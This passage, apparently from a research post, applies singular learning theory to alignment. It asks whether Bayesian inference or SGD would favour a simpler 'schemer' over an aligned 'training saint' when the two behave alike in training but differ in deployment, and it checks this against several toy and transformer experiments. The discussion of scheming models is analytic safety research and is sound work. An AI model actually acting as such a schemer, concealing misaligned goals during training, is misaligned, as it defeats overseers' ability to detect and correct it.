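With the loss gap, each new example changes the log-odds by about Δλ/n − δ. Because the first term shrinks as n grows while δ stays fixed, the simpler solution's lead grows until n = Δλ/δ, which is 25 million in this case, and peaks at about 578 bits. The more complex solution becomes more probable at about 500 million examples. Around that point, going from odds of 10 to 1 for the simpler solution to 10 to 1 against it takes only about five million more examples, or 1 per cent of the dataset.

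If a network has many solutions, the posterior can go through several such changes as n increases. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics and Machine Learning Theory* (2024) describes the posterior as jumping from one neighbourhood to another, and notes that these jumps make it hard to tell whether learning has gone wrong. Because log n / n keeps falling, each later jump reduces the loss by less per unit of λ added, if the constants are equal.

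*You Are What You Eat* applies this to alignment with the example of a simple, misaligned solution that has a slightly higher loss than a complex, aligned one. Even if the intended behaviour is the unique best fit to the training distribution, Bayesian inference on a finite dataset may favour the misaligned solution. More data from the same distribution would eventually correct this, but a larger Δλ increases the amount needed because the break-even loss gap is proportional to Δλ. With Δλ = 1,000,000 instead of 25, and a loss gap of 3 × 10⁻⁶ nats, the two solutions would still be roughly equally probable at 10¹³ examples.

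More data cannot correct the posterior's preference if two solutions have exactly the same loss. *Programs as Singularities* gives an example where the weights encode the instructions of a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. Two machines that give the right answer on every possible training input have the same loss on every dataset. As n grows, the posterior increasingly favours the one with the lower λ, even if the two behave differently on other inputs. At small or moderate n, the posterior can also favour a machine that sometimes gives wrong answers if its λ is low enough, but with enough data it favours a machine that makes no errors on those inputs.

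Two solutions tie exactly only if they make identical predictions. If they merely have equal expected losses, their total losses on n data points still differ by chance, by an amount of order √n. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*, derive the term this difference adds to the free energy. In their example, the true curve rises, stays flat and then falls, but the model can produce only a single S-shaped curve, so it can fit the rise or the fall but not both. The two best fits are mirror images with the same expected loss, but one will usually fit a given sample better.

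We can estimate how closely the predictions must agree. Let σ be the standard deviation, across examples, of the difference between the two solutions' losses. The total difference over n independent examples is then typically about σ√n. For Δλ = 25, this equals the simpler solution's advantage when σ is 0.35 nats at a million examples, but only 0.00024 nats at 10¹³. If σ is well above that level, the simpler solution is favored on only about half of datasets, because random variation in the losses outweighs its advantage.

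## Does this contradict the rule of a factor of two per bit?

The two rules don't contradict each other, because they count different bits. The factor of two per bit refers to the length of a program, which stays the same as the dataset grows. In singular learning theory, each extra bit of a suitable code also halves a solution's mass, but the solution's description in that code gets longer as the dataset grows.

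In the earlier one-weight example with excess loss w², 1 per cent of the prior remains after 10,000 examples and 0.1 per cent after a million. Specifying 1 per cent of a range takes log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits, and specifying 0.1 per cent takes 10 bits. For w⁴, the figures are 3.3 and 5 bits. The description of the flatter solution, w⁴, is therefore 3.3 bits shorter at 10,000 examples and 5 bits shorter at a million. At a factor of two per bit, this gives odds of 10 to 1 and 32 to 1, the same as n^(Δλ) with Δλ = 1/4.

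### A code that lengthens with the data

Urdshals and colleagues prove a general version of this using a two-part code. A sender transmits n examples to a receiver who knows the network's architecture. The sender first describes a probability distribution that the network can produce, then sends the examples in a code based on that distribution, which uses log(1/p) nats for an outcome with probability p. The excess length is how much longer the whole message is than it would be if both sides had known the true distribution from the start.

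An exact description could take infinitely many digits because the weights are continuous. The sender and receiver therefore agree on a finite list of distributions, chosen so that every distribution the network can produce is within a tolerance ε of one on the list, measured in expected excess loss per example. The length of each distribution's codeword is minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of weight space that produces it to within ε. If 1/1,024 of weight space does so, the codeword has 10 bits. Each extra bit corresponds to half the share of weight space, so the rule of a factor of two per bit holds by construction in this code.

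As noted earlier, the best tolerance is about 1/n. For one ordinary pinned weight, a tolerance 100 times larger shortens the description by ½ log 100, or 2.3 nats, but can add about 100 nats to the data. A tolerance 100 times smaller lengthens the description by 2.3 nats and saves at most about one nat on the data. With ε proportional to 1/n, the volume law gives

excess length = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

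These are the terms that the free-energy formula adds to the training loss. They grow with n because pinned weights need more digits.

The theorem requires independent examples and a setting of the weights that reproduces the true distribution exactly. It also concerns distributions rather than individual solutions, so a schemer and a training saint with identical outputs on the training distribution would share a codeword. To compare them, we have to give each solution its own codeword, with a length based on the volume of weights around it. The two lengths then differ by Δλ log n plus a constant.

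### Information stored with a margin

Some of the information a network stores needs no more digits as n grows. Suppose a weight w has a uniform prior between −1 and 1, and only its sign affects the network's output. If the correct answer requires a positive weight, 0.001 works as well as 0.9. Half the range works at every n, so this weight uses one bit and adds nothing to λ. Ten such weights use ten bits, and a solution without them has an advantage of 1,024 to 1 whether n is a thousand or a trillion. If the ten weights were instead pinned to specific values, Δλ would be 5 and n^(Δλ) would be 10³⁰ at a million examples.

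Information stored with a margin therefore follows the fixed-rate rule, and finely tuned information follows the n^(Δλ) rule. A goal could involve both kinds of information. Even if the goal is simple to describe in words, we can't infer from that how much of it the network stores in each way.

A smooth threshold is less clear-cut. Suppose the correct answer is always the same and the network gives it a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−kw)), where k sets the steepness. The loss is approximately exp(−kw) for positive w. It never reaches zero, so a larger weight is always slightly better, and the best weight in the range is w = 1. The next table gives the number of bits needed to pick out the weights whose excess loss is below 1/n. The entries are new calculations from the volume of those weights.

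| How the weight affects the loss | n = 10³ | n = 10⁶ | n = 10¹³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard threshold | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Smooth threshold, k = 100 | 1.1 bits | 1.2 bits | 1.5 bits |
| Smooth threshold, k = 10 | 2.7 bits | 9.8 bits | 33 bits |
| Excess loss w² | 5 bits | 10 bits | 22 bits |

The steep threshold behaves almost like a hard one throughout, but the gentle one does so only up to about e¹⁰, or 22,000, examples. Beyond that point, there is enough data to distinguish w = 1 from slightly smaller weights. The excess loss rises linearly from the edge of the range, so λ = 1 and the weight requires one more bit each time n doubles.

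The steep threshold also has λ = 1, but this only becomes apparent when n approaches e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. For any realistic dataset, its exact λ would greatly overstate how fast the penalty grows. *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* raises a related concern about networks whose activation functions are not polynomials. It compares asking which singularity controls a task to asking what polynomial degree a general function has, which may not be a useful question.

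Even a steep threshold offers no margin if the network has to output an exact probability. If the correct answer is "yes" 90 per cent of the time, w must make the output 0.9, and more data restricts the output to a narrower range around that value. A wide margin is possible when the network can move its output towards certainty and keep it there.

Redundancy can also reduce λ. *Programs as Singularities* lets a computer misread each symbol of a program with a small probability, and treats these error rates as weights. If a single misreading can change the output, the excess loss grows as the square of the error rate, so the symbol adds 1/2 to λ. Three symbols that matter independently add 3/2. Now suppose instead that the three symbols are copies of one bit and the program takes a majority vote. A wrong output requires two misreadings, so the excess loss behaves like

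(w₁w₂ + w₁w₃ + w₂w₃)²

The volume law then gives λ = 3/4. This simplified case leaves out the instructions for taking the vote, but the paper proves more generally that error correction puts upper bounds on λ. Storing three copies still gives a higher λ than storing one copy and leaving two symbols unused, which would give λ = 1/2.

### How λ differs from Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen universal computer. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) shows that short programs can gain an advantage without a prior that explicitly favours them. Suppose every program is a string of T bits, all strings are equally likely, and a task requires specific values for only the first ℓ bits. The other T − ℓ bits can take any value, so they cancel out, as the free bits did in Hubinger's sum over long-term goals. The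 fraction of strings that perform the task is therefore 2^(−ℓ).

The unused bits play the same role as free weights. *The RLCT =λ first-order term for in-distribution generalization error*, an online discussion, describes this padding as the essential idea of singular learning theory, and the theory as a way to quantify it for continuous models. But fixing one bit of a program always halves the number of possible strings. Fixing a weight has no such constant factor, because a weight is a real number with no last digit.

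Troiani and Murfet (2026) connect the two cases in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*. The Solomonoff distribution assigns a data sequence a probability by summing 2^(−length) over all programs whose output begins with that sequence. Some of these programs draw random weights for a model and then generate data from it. They construct one machine that does this for any n. It starts with coarse weights and reads more random digits as it goes, so that rounding changes the log-probability of example t by at most 1/t². These errors add up to at most π²/6 for any amount of data, so the machine's probability for the data stays within a factor of about 5.2 of the Bayesian one.

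By the millionth example, the machine has read about 40 bits for each weight. Any one string of random bits is extremely improbable, but a huge number of strings lead to weights that predict the data about equally well. Together they give

−log M ≤ nL_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

where M is the Solomonoff probability of the data. The length of the architecture's description goes into the constant, and the digits of the weights produce the λ log n. Every program in the sum still loses a factor of two per bit. The n^(-λ) rate comes from adding up a great many programs.

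This is an upper bound, and Solomonoff induction can sometimes do much better. If a coin is fair, a short program can specify that the probability of heads is exactly 1/2, using a fixed number of bits regardless of the number of tosses. A model with an adjustable weight has to locate 1/2 within a continuous range, which takes about 10 bits at a million tosses and 22 bits at 10¹³. The distribution's Kolmogorov complexity is small and constant in both cases. Similarly, a goal might have a very short exact description but depend on weights that the network must keep tuning.

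*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) points out, much as Belrose and Pope did, that we can interpret any prior as a preference for simplicity by giving probable things short codewords. In that sense, the rule of a factor of two per bit holds for every prior.

### Does a low λ mean a simple function?

*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023) argues that the theory does not explain which functions neural networks tend to learn. A network with 500,000 weights can learn from 50,000 images of handwritten digits and do well on new ones, although it could also express many functions that fit the same images and fail on others. The posterior favours solutions with low λ, but Skalse objects that this would explain the network's success only if low λ went with simple functions, which the general theory does not guarantee.

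Skalse's example is a model with 15 weights that produces polynomials of degree four. The constant coefficient is a single weight, the coefficient of x is a product of two weights, and so on up to a product of five weights for x⁴. The only data point is at x = 1, where the output should be 1. He argues that the more complicated polynomials have lower λ because their weights can move in more directions without changing the function.

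Murfet, who helped develop the theory's applications to neural networks, replied in the comments that he was not sure which solution had the lower λ. Neither of them calculates λ, but we can. The five coefficients only have to add up to 1 to fit the data point. Whatever the other four are, we can choose the constant coefficient to make the sum 1, so the data point constrains only one combination of the coefficients. Hence λ = 1/2 at every solution, including the constant polynomial and x⁴. If the data covered many values of x instead, they would determine all five coefficients, and λ would be 5/2 whichever polynomial was correct.

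The example therefore doesn't show that low λ can go with high complexity, but it does illustrate Skalse's broader point that the prior matters. If the weights range from −1 to 1, a product of five of them is usually tiny, and most solutions have only a small x⁴ term. If they range from −10 to 10, most solutions have large high-degree terms that nearly cancel at x = 1. Changing the range reverses the preference without changing λ, because it affects only the constant term in the log posterior odds.

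We can easily build the kind of example Skalse wanted. Suppose a model has one weight and its excess loss is w²(1 − w)⁴. At w = 0 it outputs zero for every input. At w = 1 it also outputs zero on every training input, but produces a very complicated pattern on other inputs. Then λ = 1/2 for the simple function and 1/4 for the complicated one, so with enough data the posterior favours the complicated function.

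Murfet accepts that such models exist. In his reply to Skalse, he says λ was never meant to measure a function's complexity independently of the model. He calls Kolmogorov complexity, the information needed to specify a program on a universal computer, a kind of absolute measure. The learning coefficient is a relative measure, the information needed per sample to refine a parameter that is already almost correct. A model can require more information to refine an intuitively simple solution than a complicated one.

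In his answer, Murfet defends the theorem but concedes much of the criticism. He thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with so many weights can generalise at all, but does not yet explain why neural networks do so on real data. Skalse thinks low λ probably goes with simple functions in neural networks, but that this is an extra assumption which needs its own evidence.

Skalse goes too far in saying that the theory abstracts away from both the prior and the map from weights to functions. The free-energy formula has the same form for any map, and the prior affects only the constant if it is positive at the solutions, but the value of λ depends on the map, as the last example shows. Even so, we can't infer Δλ from how short the descriptions of two goals are in English or Python. We have to calculate or measure it for the weights that implement those goals.

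Skalse's explanation is closer to the rule of a factor of two per bit. He argues that randomly chosen weights produce a particular function with probability roughly 2^(−K), where K is the function's complexity, and that SGD is similar to sampling from the weights that fit the data. His argument requires each function to occupy a definite volume of weight space, as it does when the network's answers are yes or no and the weights have a margin. His account and the n^(-λ) rate can therefore both hold in one network, for different parts of what it stores.

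### A bound that covers new inputs

The learning coefficient depends only on the training distribution, but the difference between a schemer and a training saint lies in what they do elsewhere. Bushnaq derives a bound that covers other inputs too. He considers a Bayesian learner that starts with a uniform prior over a box of weights and predicts yes-or-no labels, averaging over the posterior each time. Let w* be any setting of the weights in the box, and let C be minus log₂ of the share of the box whose predictions match those of w* closely. Matching means that the log-probabilities differ by no more than ε bits on every possible input. Then, over n examples,

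learner's total expected loss ≤ C + nε + total expected loss of w*

To prove the bound, we write the learner's probability for the whole sequence of labels as the average, over the box, of the probability that each setting of the weights gives it. The matching settings make up a share 2^(−C) of the box, and each gives the sequence at least 2^(−nε) times the probability that w* does. The other settings can only add to the average, so it is at least 2^(−C−nε) times the probability from w*. Taking minus log₂ gives the bound. For example, if C = 100 and ε = 0.0001, the learner loses at most 200 bits more than w* over a million examples.

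The bound holds for every n and does not require the inputs to come from a single distribution, so training and deployment inputs can differ completely. In exchange, C counts only weight settings that match w* on every input, while the volume that defines λ includes any whose average excess loss is small on the training distribution. A weight that affects only inputs outside that distribution therefore adds nothing to λ but can add to C. The edited version of *From SLT to AIT* says that specifying a solution for all inputs presumably takes at least as many bits as specifying one for the training distribution.

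The two bit counts can also grow at different rates on the same inputs. Moving an ordinary pinned weight by a small amount h changes the log-probabilities in proportion to h, but the average excess loss in proportion to h². Getting the log-probabilities to within 1/n therefore takes about log₂ n bits per weight in Bushnaq's bound, while getting the average excess loss to within 1/n takes ½ log₂ n under the free-energy formula. Bushnaq leaves open whether C generally grows as some new coefficient times log₂(1/ε).

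His bound limits the total error but not when the errors happen. Suppose a schemer and an intended model do equally well in training, and the posterior favours the schemer by 2⁵⁰ to 1. During deployment, whenever the two differ, the schemer gives the correct output a probability of 1/1,024. If the learner sees the correct answer each time, five such inputs are enough to make the odds even. These errors fit within the bound because specifying the intended model takes at least about 50 bits. A network whose weights are fixed after training could keep making the same error indefinitely.

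Bushnaq then asks whether learning with networks is nearly equivalent to learning with programs, and states two conjectures. The first is that a learner using programs with limited time and memory predicts nearly as well as any given network, apart from a penalty for specifying that network and its architecture. He guesses that something like this is true, because a computer can simulate a network to any desired precision.

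The second conjecture is the reverse, that a learner using a network predicts nearly as well as any short program, apart from a fixed overhead for simulating a computer inside the network. Bushnaq labels this "likely false" for arbitrary architectures. His definition of a network is broad enough to include families of polynomials, which cannot simulate a general computer. He hoped the conjecture would hold for transformers that write out their reasoning, which can simulate one, but he could not prove it.

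The rule of a factor of two per bit needs this second conjecture, and the other evidence on it is mixed. Ebtekar and colleagues think there is some evidence that frontier AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) discusses experiments by Mingard and colleagues, who found that small networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions. It expresses doubt that treating this tendency as a stand-in for Solomonoff's prior is useful or even meaningful. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) relates the size of a network's weights to program length, but reports partly negative results on whether a prior that favours small weights matches one that favours short programs. In one case, the probability of drawing a network with small weights goes to zero as networks become infinitely wide, whereas any reasonable prior over programs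 gives some probability to short ones.

In a comment on *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq explains that his proof got stuck when he tried to store each bit of a program in one ReLU neuron. A shorter program leaves some neurons unused, and a very negative bias (the constant added to a neuron's input) keeps them from firing. Their other weights can then take almost any value that doesn't overwhelm the bias, but the proof requires these weights to be completely unconstrained.

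Suppose the weights of a neuron that stores a program bit must lie within 1/1,024 of their possible volume, a restriction of 10 bits, while those of an unused neuron must lie within a quarter of it, a restriction of 2 bits. Shortening the program by one bit then makes the allowed volume 2^8 = 256 times larger, so the shorter program is favoured by 256 to 1. These odds don't change with n, but the factor per bit of program is 256 instead of two.

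## Does this trade-off appear in trained networks?

Researchers have tested the trade-off between loss and λ in two ways. Some draw samples from a small network's posterior and count how many land near each solution, which tests the free-energy formula directly. Others train networks by SGD and check whether solutions appear in the order the formula suggests. The second test also assumes that training behaves something like Bayesian inference.

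### Sampling the posterior of a toy network

Chen and colleagues ran the first direct test on the toy network described earlier, whose solutions include a pentagon and a hexagon. Each training example has only one non-zero input, with a random value between 0 and 1. The network has 18 weights. At the hexagon, only rotating the whole figure leaves the loss unchanged, so the other 17 independent directions affect the loss and λ = 8.5. At the pentagon, the sixth input's three weights can also change without affecting the loss, so λ = 7. The pentagon has the lower λ but the higher loss, so it should dominate on small datasets and the hexagon on large ones.

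For each value of n, they generated ten datasets and ran six Markov chains on each, which are random walks designed to visit every region of weight space in proportion to its posterior mass. They sorted the samples by how many corners the polygon had and how many biases were positive. The hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples, and the formula had predicted 601.

In a version with five inputs, the posterior switched from a square to a pentagon. A square with one extra positive bias never dominated, although its loss is lower than the plain square's (0.05667 against 0.06667). The formula had also predicted this. *Toy models of superposition 2*, an online write-up, reports reproducing the original results before moving on to other kinds of input, which adds some independent support.

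The match between 601 and the sampled range is less precise than it looks, partly because of a factor of one half. The paper's probability model gives each example a loss of half the squared reconstruction error, plus a constant. The published losses of the pentagon and the hexagon, 0.06874 and 0.04819, use the full squared error, as does the calculation that gives 601. Halving the gap between these losses raises the prediction based on the loss and λ alone from about 445 examples to about 1,010, and the prediction that includes the prior from 601 to about 1,320. The paper does not reconcile the two versions. The sampler may also have used the full squared error, which would explain a switch at 600 to 700, but errors in the prediction's constant term could produce the same agreement by chance.

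The constant that separates 445 from 601 includes only the prior density at the centre of each solution, not the curvature of the loss or the size of the flat regions. At the pentagon, the sixth bias must be negative and the sixth vector must be shorter than about 0.53. Under the prior, at most 7 per cent of settings meet both conditions, which reduces the pentagon's mass by a factor of at least 15. This roughly cancels the factor of 16 by which the prior density favours the pentagon, so the prediction is again about 450, without allowing for curvature.

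With the halved losses, the switch would happen at 650 only if the omitted constants favoured the hexagon by a factor of about 330. The flat region could account for a factor of 15, and curvature would have to account for the remaining factor of 22. These are new calculations from the paper's figures, and they leave both versions possible.

Even with the constants settled, a single crossover is a weak test of the log n rate. At n = 601, the λ term is 1.5 log n, or 9.6 nats, and a fixed penalty of 9.6 nats would predict the same crossover. The two penalties differ little between 400 and 1,000 examples, where 1.5 log n grows by only 1.4 nats while the loss gap changes the log-odds by 12.3 nats. Below 400 examples, the samples spread out so widely that Chen and colleagues advise against drawing strong conclusions from them.

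Chen and colleagues' experiment shows that a solution with higher loss and lower λ can dominate a real posterior at moderate n, and that a lower-loss solution overtakes it at roughly the predicted dataset size. A sharper test would take two solutions with equal loss, sample the posterior at several values of n, and check that the log-odds in favour of the lower-λ solution rise by Δλ each time n grows by a factor of e.

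### Gradient descent stops at the pentagon

Chen and colleagues also trained the six-input network by SGD on 1,000 examples, starting close to a square. The loss typically stayed level for long stretches, and each plateau matched a polygon in their catalogue. In some runs the loss then dropped suddenly as the network moved from one polygon to another, and the estimated λ rose at each drop.

Chen and colleagues never saw SGD move from the pentagon to the hexagon. At 1,000 examples, the sampled posterior consisted mostly of hexagons, so Bayesian inference and SGD favoured different solutions on datasets of the same size. They suggest that the move may be possible but very unlikely at any one step. The posterior odds between two solutions don't depend on how far apart they are or whether a barrier of high loss separates them.

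They therefore propose a weaker connection, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis: whenever SGD moves from one solution to another, the posterior switches between the same two solutions at some dataset size n. The posterior can also switch without SGD making the corresponding move, as in the missing step from pentagon to hexagon.

If we ignore constants, the hypothesis predicts that every move that lowers the loss also raises λ. A move that lowered both would have no antecedent, because the second solution would have more posterior mass at every n. All the moves in the experiments fit this pattern. If we include constants, two moves between highly degenerate squares become inconclusive, because the predicted switches occur at such small n that slight errors in λ or the constants could remove them.

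Loss can also fall as complexity rises without any Bayesian mechanism. In deep linear networks, this happens because gradient descent learns the strongest patterns in the data first and weaker ones later. A rising λ during training is therefore consistent with the hypothesis but doesn't distinguish it from other accounts of why networks learn simple things first. The hypothesis also doesn't relate a number of training steps to a value of n, so a rising λ can test only the direction of the trade-off.

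### Transformers that leave a general solution

Carroll and colleagues looked for the same trade-off in transformers, the type of network used for large language models. Each transformer had two layers and 2.65 million weights. Each training sequence contained 16 noisy examples of a linear relationship with eight coefficients, and the network had to predict each output from the examples before it. The researchers fixed M sets of coefficients, called tasks, in advance and generated every training sequence from one of them.

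A network can solve this problem in two ways. It can use ridge regression, which estimates the coefficients from the examples and works for any task, or it can memorise the M tasks and work out which best fits the examples. Memorising gives a lower loss on the training distribution for every finite M, but fails on new tasks. As M grows, this gap in loss narrows, and the memorising solution should need a higher λ to store more tasks.

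| Number of tasks (M) | Path during training |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Goes directly to memorising |
| 6 and 8 | Turns slightly towards ridge regression, then memorises |
| 16 to 128 | Approaches ridge regression, then memorises |
| 182 and 256 | Approaches ridge regression, then ends between the two |
| 362 or more | Goes to ridge regression and stays there |

The results in the middle rows resemble a posterior that first favours a simpler solution and then a more accurate one. The first phase also lasts longer with more tasks. Performance on new tasks peaked after about 2,600 training steps with 16 tasks, and after 14,700 with 128 tasks.

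Carroll and colleagues estimated λ for the fully trained networks to see whether it followed the same pattern. For the memorising networks, λ rose with M and passed the value for ridge regression at around the number of tasks where the detour began, as their explanation requires. But λ stopped rising above 32 tasks, which they had not expected, and they suggest the networks may have memorised the tasks incompletely. They could not estimate λ for a memorising solution at 362 tasks or more, because no network reached one.

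For some intermediate values of M, the estimate of λ jumped during training at about the time the network started to move away from ridge regression. For larger intermediate values of M, the jump was faint or absent, possibly because λ was falling in all the networks at that stage for other reasons.

The networks with 362 or more tasks are a problem for the Bayesian account, which predicts that the more accurate solution will eventually dominate. The paper considers several explanations but reaches no firm conclusion. They include too little training, too little capacity to memorise so many tasks, and a loss of flexibility as some weights collapse towards zero. Smaller networks had slightly lower thresholds, which suggests that capacity plays some part.

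We can use the free-energy formula to check whether too little training data could be the reason. After four examples from a sequence, ridge regression has no information about four of the eight directions in which the task can vary, so its expected squared error is about 4 before noise. A network that had memorised 362 tasks could usually identify the right one from the same four examples. At the experiment's noise level, the memorising solution gains an advantage of roughly ten nats per sequence from this prediction alone. Over the 153.6 million training sequences, this adds up to more than a billion nats.

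The λ term cannot offset this much, because λ is at most half the number of weights, or about 1.3 million, which limits λ log n to 25 million nats. If the network can represent the memorising solution, the Bayesian posterior would favour it overwhelmingly. More training steps might still move the network away from ridge regression, but the delay would then come from the optimiser, not a shortage of data.

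The timing of the detour doesn't match the formula either. With 128 tasks, the network performed best on new tasks after about 15 million sequences. Even with the largest Δλ the number of weights allows, an advantage of ten nats per sequence would put the Bayesian switch at about 1.9 million sequences, ignoring the constant term. A realistic Δλ would put it much earlier. So the experiment supports the direction of the trade-off, but we can't treat the number of sequences seen in training as the n in the formula.

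### Grokking as a move to lower λ

Chen's and Carroll's networks moved to solutions with lower loss. Grokking is the closest these experiments come to the case of a schemer and a training saint with equal loss, because a network that has memorised its training examples already has almost no training loss.

Cullen and colleagues trained networks with 100 random seeds on modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number, here 53. The networks quickly fitted the training examples but did badly on other examples for a long time. The estimated λ then rose to a peak and fell, while accuracy on the other examples climbed and training accuracy stayed the same. The estimates used only training data, yet they fell as the networks learned to generalise.

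The formula predicts this direction for a near-tie, but the λ term alone doesn't explain the delay. Cullen and colleagues therefore use λ to rank the solutions and attribute the timing of the switch to the optimiser. They leave open a full theoretical connection between the two.

The evidence that grokking lowers λ comes from the paper's measurements, because its formulas do not establish the ranking. With 1,024 hidden neurons and p = 53, the formula for memorising gives a λ between about 2,800 and 27,000, while the generic formula for the general solution gives about 81,000. These figures are not directly comparable, because the formula for memorising treats the network's first layer as frozen. The general solution can have a lower λ if it effectively uses fewer neurons, but it would have to use no more than 343 of the 1,024 to get below 27,000. In the experiments, the final λ kept growing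 with the network's width, even though networks of every width learned to generalise.

Training also included weight decay, which penalises large weights, so it can favour one solution over another with the same loss. Some of the fall in λ could come from this penalty. In the Bayesian formula, a preference for small weights is part of the prior and affects only the constant term.

*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tests whether free energy can predict how long grokking takes. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on modular addition with p = 53, using 40 per cent of the possible pairs, and 168 of them grokked. His hypothesis, adapted from the Arrhenius law in chemistry, was that the waiting time depends exponentially on the change in free energy. A line fitted to the 168 runs sloped in the direction he expected,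 but the fit was poor. When he repeated the test on the toy autoencoder, even the direction of the slope depended on how he identified the transitions, and he called the result inconclusive.

The weak fit is to be expected, because the Arrhenius law relates the speed of a reaction to the height of the barrier between two states, and Lakkapragada measured only the difference between the states. He suggests estimating the barriers as a next step. His training sets had about 1,100 pairs, so if the general solution's λ were lower by one, the formula would give odds of about 1,100 to 1 in its favour at equal loss, but those odds can't be used to estimate how many steps SGD needs to cross a barrier.

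Lakkapragada also mentions a case where the ranking was reversed. On a sine-fitting task, a wide network that memorised had a lower λ than a small model that was built from sine waves and generalised. The two had different architectures, so this doesn't contradict the formula, which compares solutions within one network. But it is another reason not to infer a low λ from how simple a model's behaviour appears.

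The optimiser's settings can also determine which solution a network learns. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) studies modular addition near the boundary between enough data to generalise and too little, where both general and memorising solutions can exist. A small learning rate (the size of each training step) more often led to the general solution. Larger steps tended to carry the network out of the region that leads to the general solution and into a memorising solution. The learning rate does not appear in the Bayesian posterior, so the posterior odds cannot account for this difference.

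### Does gradient descent sample from the posterior?

In each of these experiments, the optimiser affects the outcome in ways the free-energy formula omits. Levine notes that singular learning theory is exact only for Bayesian learning, but adds that SGD may be closer to Bayesian learning than it seems. Khan and Rue, whose work he cites, derive SGD and many other training methods as approximations to a single Bayesian update rule. That derivation does not by itself show that SGD visits distant solutions in proportion to their posterior mass.

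One obstacle is that the usual derivations remove the differences in λ that we want to study. An older result by Mandt and colleagues relates SGD to a posterior by assuming that the loss is quadratic around each minimum, which makes Δλ zero between any two solutions.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker drop that assumption in their porous-material model of SGD. They note that late in training, weights drift more slowly than they would under ordinary random motion, and they explain the slowdown by the shape of the low-loss region, which λ describes. But when they derive the modified posterior that SGD settles into, they assume that λ is roughly constant throughout the region. Their result therefore supports comparing SGD with Bayesian inference around one solution, but it does not give the odds between two solutions with different λ.

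Barriers hinder even algorithms designed to sample from the posterior. *From Global to Local* (2025) reviews results on Langevin sampling, which follows the gradient of the loss and adds random noise at each step. It concludes that these samplers are unlikely to explore the whole posterior when the loss has many flat directions, and that existing guarantees rely on assumptions that probably fail for neural networks.

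Chen and colleagues ran into a similar problem with a different sampler when they increased n to 4,000. Most of their chains started near a pentagon with an extra positive bias and rarely left, and only one of these reached the hexagon. Both solutions have λ = 8.5, so the loss gap and the prior determine the predicted odds, which favour the hexagon by more than a billion to one, with or without the disputed factor of one half. The sampler's results depended mostly on where the chains started. If a method built for sampling can fail this badly with 18 weights, we should not assume that SGD reproduces the posterior odds in a network with billions of weights.

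Noise can nevertheless favour lower λ when no barrier separates the solutions. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* analyses a network that has reached zero loss and keeps moving under random noise that is equally strong in every direction. In the earlier example with loss a²b⁴, suppose the weights start on the line a = 0, where λ = 1/2, with b some way from zero. Noise keeps pushing a away from zero, and the loss pushes it back.

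The valley around this line widens as b shrinks. Random movement therefore carries the weights towards the wider part, as though a force of strength 2/b were pulling b towards zero. The pull grows without limit as b approaches zero. Once the weights reach the line b = 0, where λ = 1/4, they stay on it.

This result is closer to an exact tie than the experiments are, because the loss is zero along the whole path. It also shows how training could favour a lower λ even if the amount of data stays fixed. In this model, the inverse of the learning rate replaces n. The mass near a solution in the long-run distribution therefore scales as the learning rate to the power λ. Halving the learning rate multiplies the long-run odds in favour of the simpler solution by about 2^(Δλ), just as doubling n does in the Bayesian formula.

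The paper describes a candidate for the limiting motion but does not prove that the full process converges to it. Its method does not immediately extend to noise that varies with direction, as SGD noise generally does. The loss must also be analytic, which excludes ReLU networks. The weights can reach a solution with lower λ only along a path of zero loss. If a schemer and a training saint have the same training loss but no path of equally low loss connects them, this mechanism cannot move the network from one to the other, however large Δλ is.

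## Which values of n and λ apply to a large language model?

In the toy experiments, researchers generated the n examples themselves and could often calculate λ by hand. For a language model, n is less clear because the training data can be counted in several units and come from several stages, and we can only estimate λ.

### Tokens, sequences and episodes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict each token from those before it. The Pythia models, which are open and often used to study training, were each trained on about 300 billion tokens, in sequences of 2,048. So n is about 3 × 10¹¹ if each token counts as an example, or 1.5 × 10⁸ if each sequence does.

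The free-energy formula requires independent examples, and neighbouring tokens are not independent. Urdshals and colleagues call this a severe weakness of the theory when applied to language. For the first stage of training, they address it by treating each full sequence as one example, because the training procedure feeds in sequences as if they were independent. Chen and Murfet (2025) do the same in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*. The loss on a sequence is then the sum of the losses on its tokens.

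The posterior is the same whether n counts tokens or sequences, because the excess loss per sequence is 2,048 times the average excess loss per token, which leaves the total over the dataset unchanged. Multiplying the loss by a constant doesn't change λ. Counting sequences instead of tokens lowers λ log n by λ log 2048 and raises the constant term by the same amount. The unit makes a difference only if we then set the constant C to 1, as in the earlier tables. With Δλ = 25, switching from tokens to sequences would then remove 275 bits from the simpler solution's advantage.

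The more important number is how many examples constrain a particular weight. Suppose a weight affects the prediction on only one example in a million. Its average excess loss is 10⁻⁶w² instead of w², so 10¹³ examples constrain it only as tightly as 10⁷ examples constrain an ordinary weight. As with the weakly curved weight in the earlier example, the factor of 10⁻⁶ changes the constant but not λ. For weights that specify a goal, the most informative n is therefore the number of examples on which small changes to those weights affect the loss.

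Many of those examples may come from later stages of training. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training reinforces whatever earns reward in each attempt, or episode. The last two sizes in the table are only illustrations.

| What counts as an example | n | Bits per unit of λ |
|---|---|---|
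| Tokens in Pythia's training | 3 × 10¹¹ | 38 |
| Sequences in Pythia's training | 1.5 × 10⁸ | 27 |
| Episodes of reinforcement learning | 10⁶ | 20 |
| Fine-tuning examples | 10⁵ | 17 |

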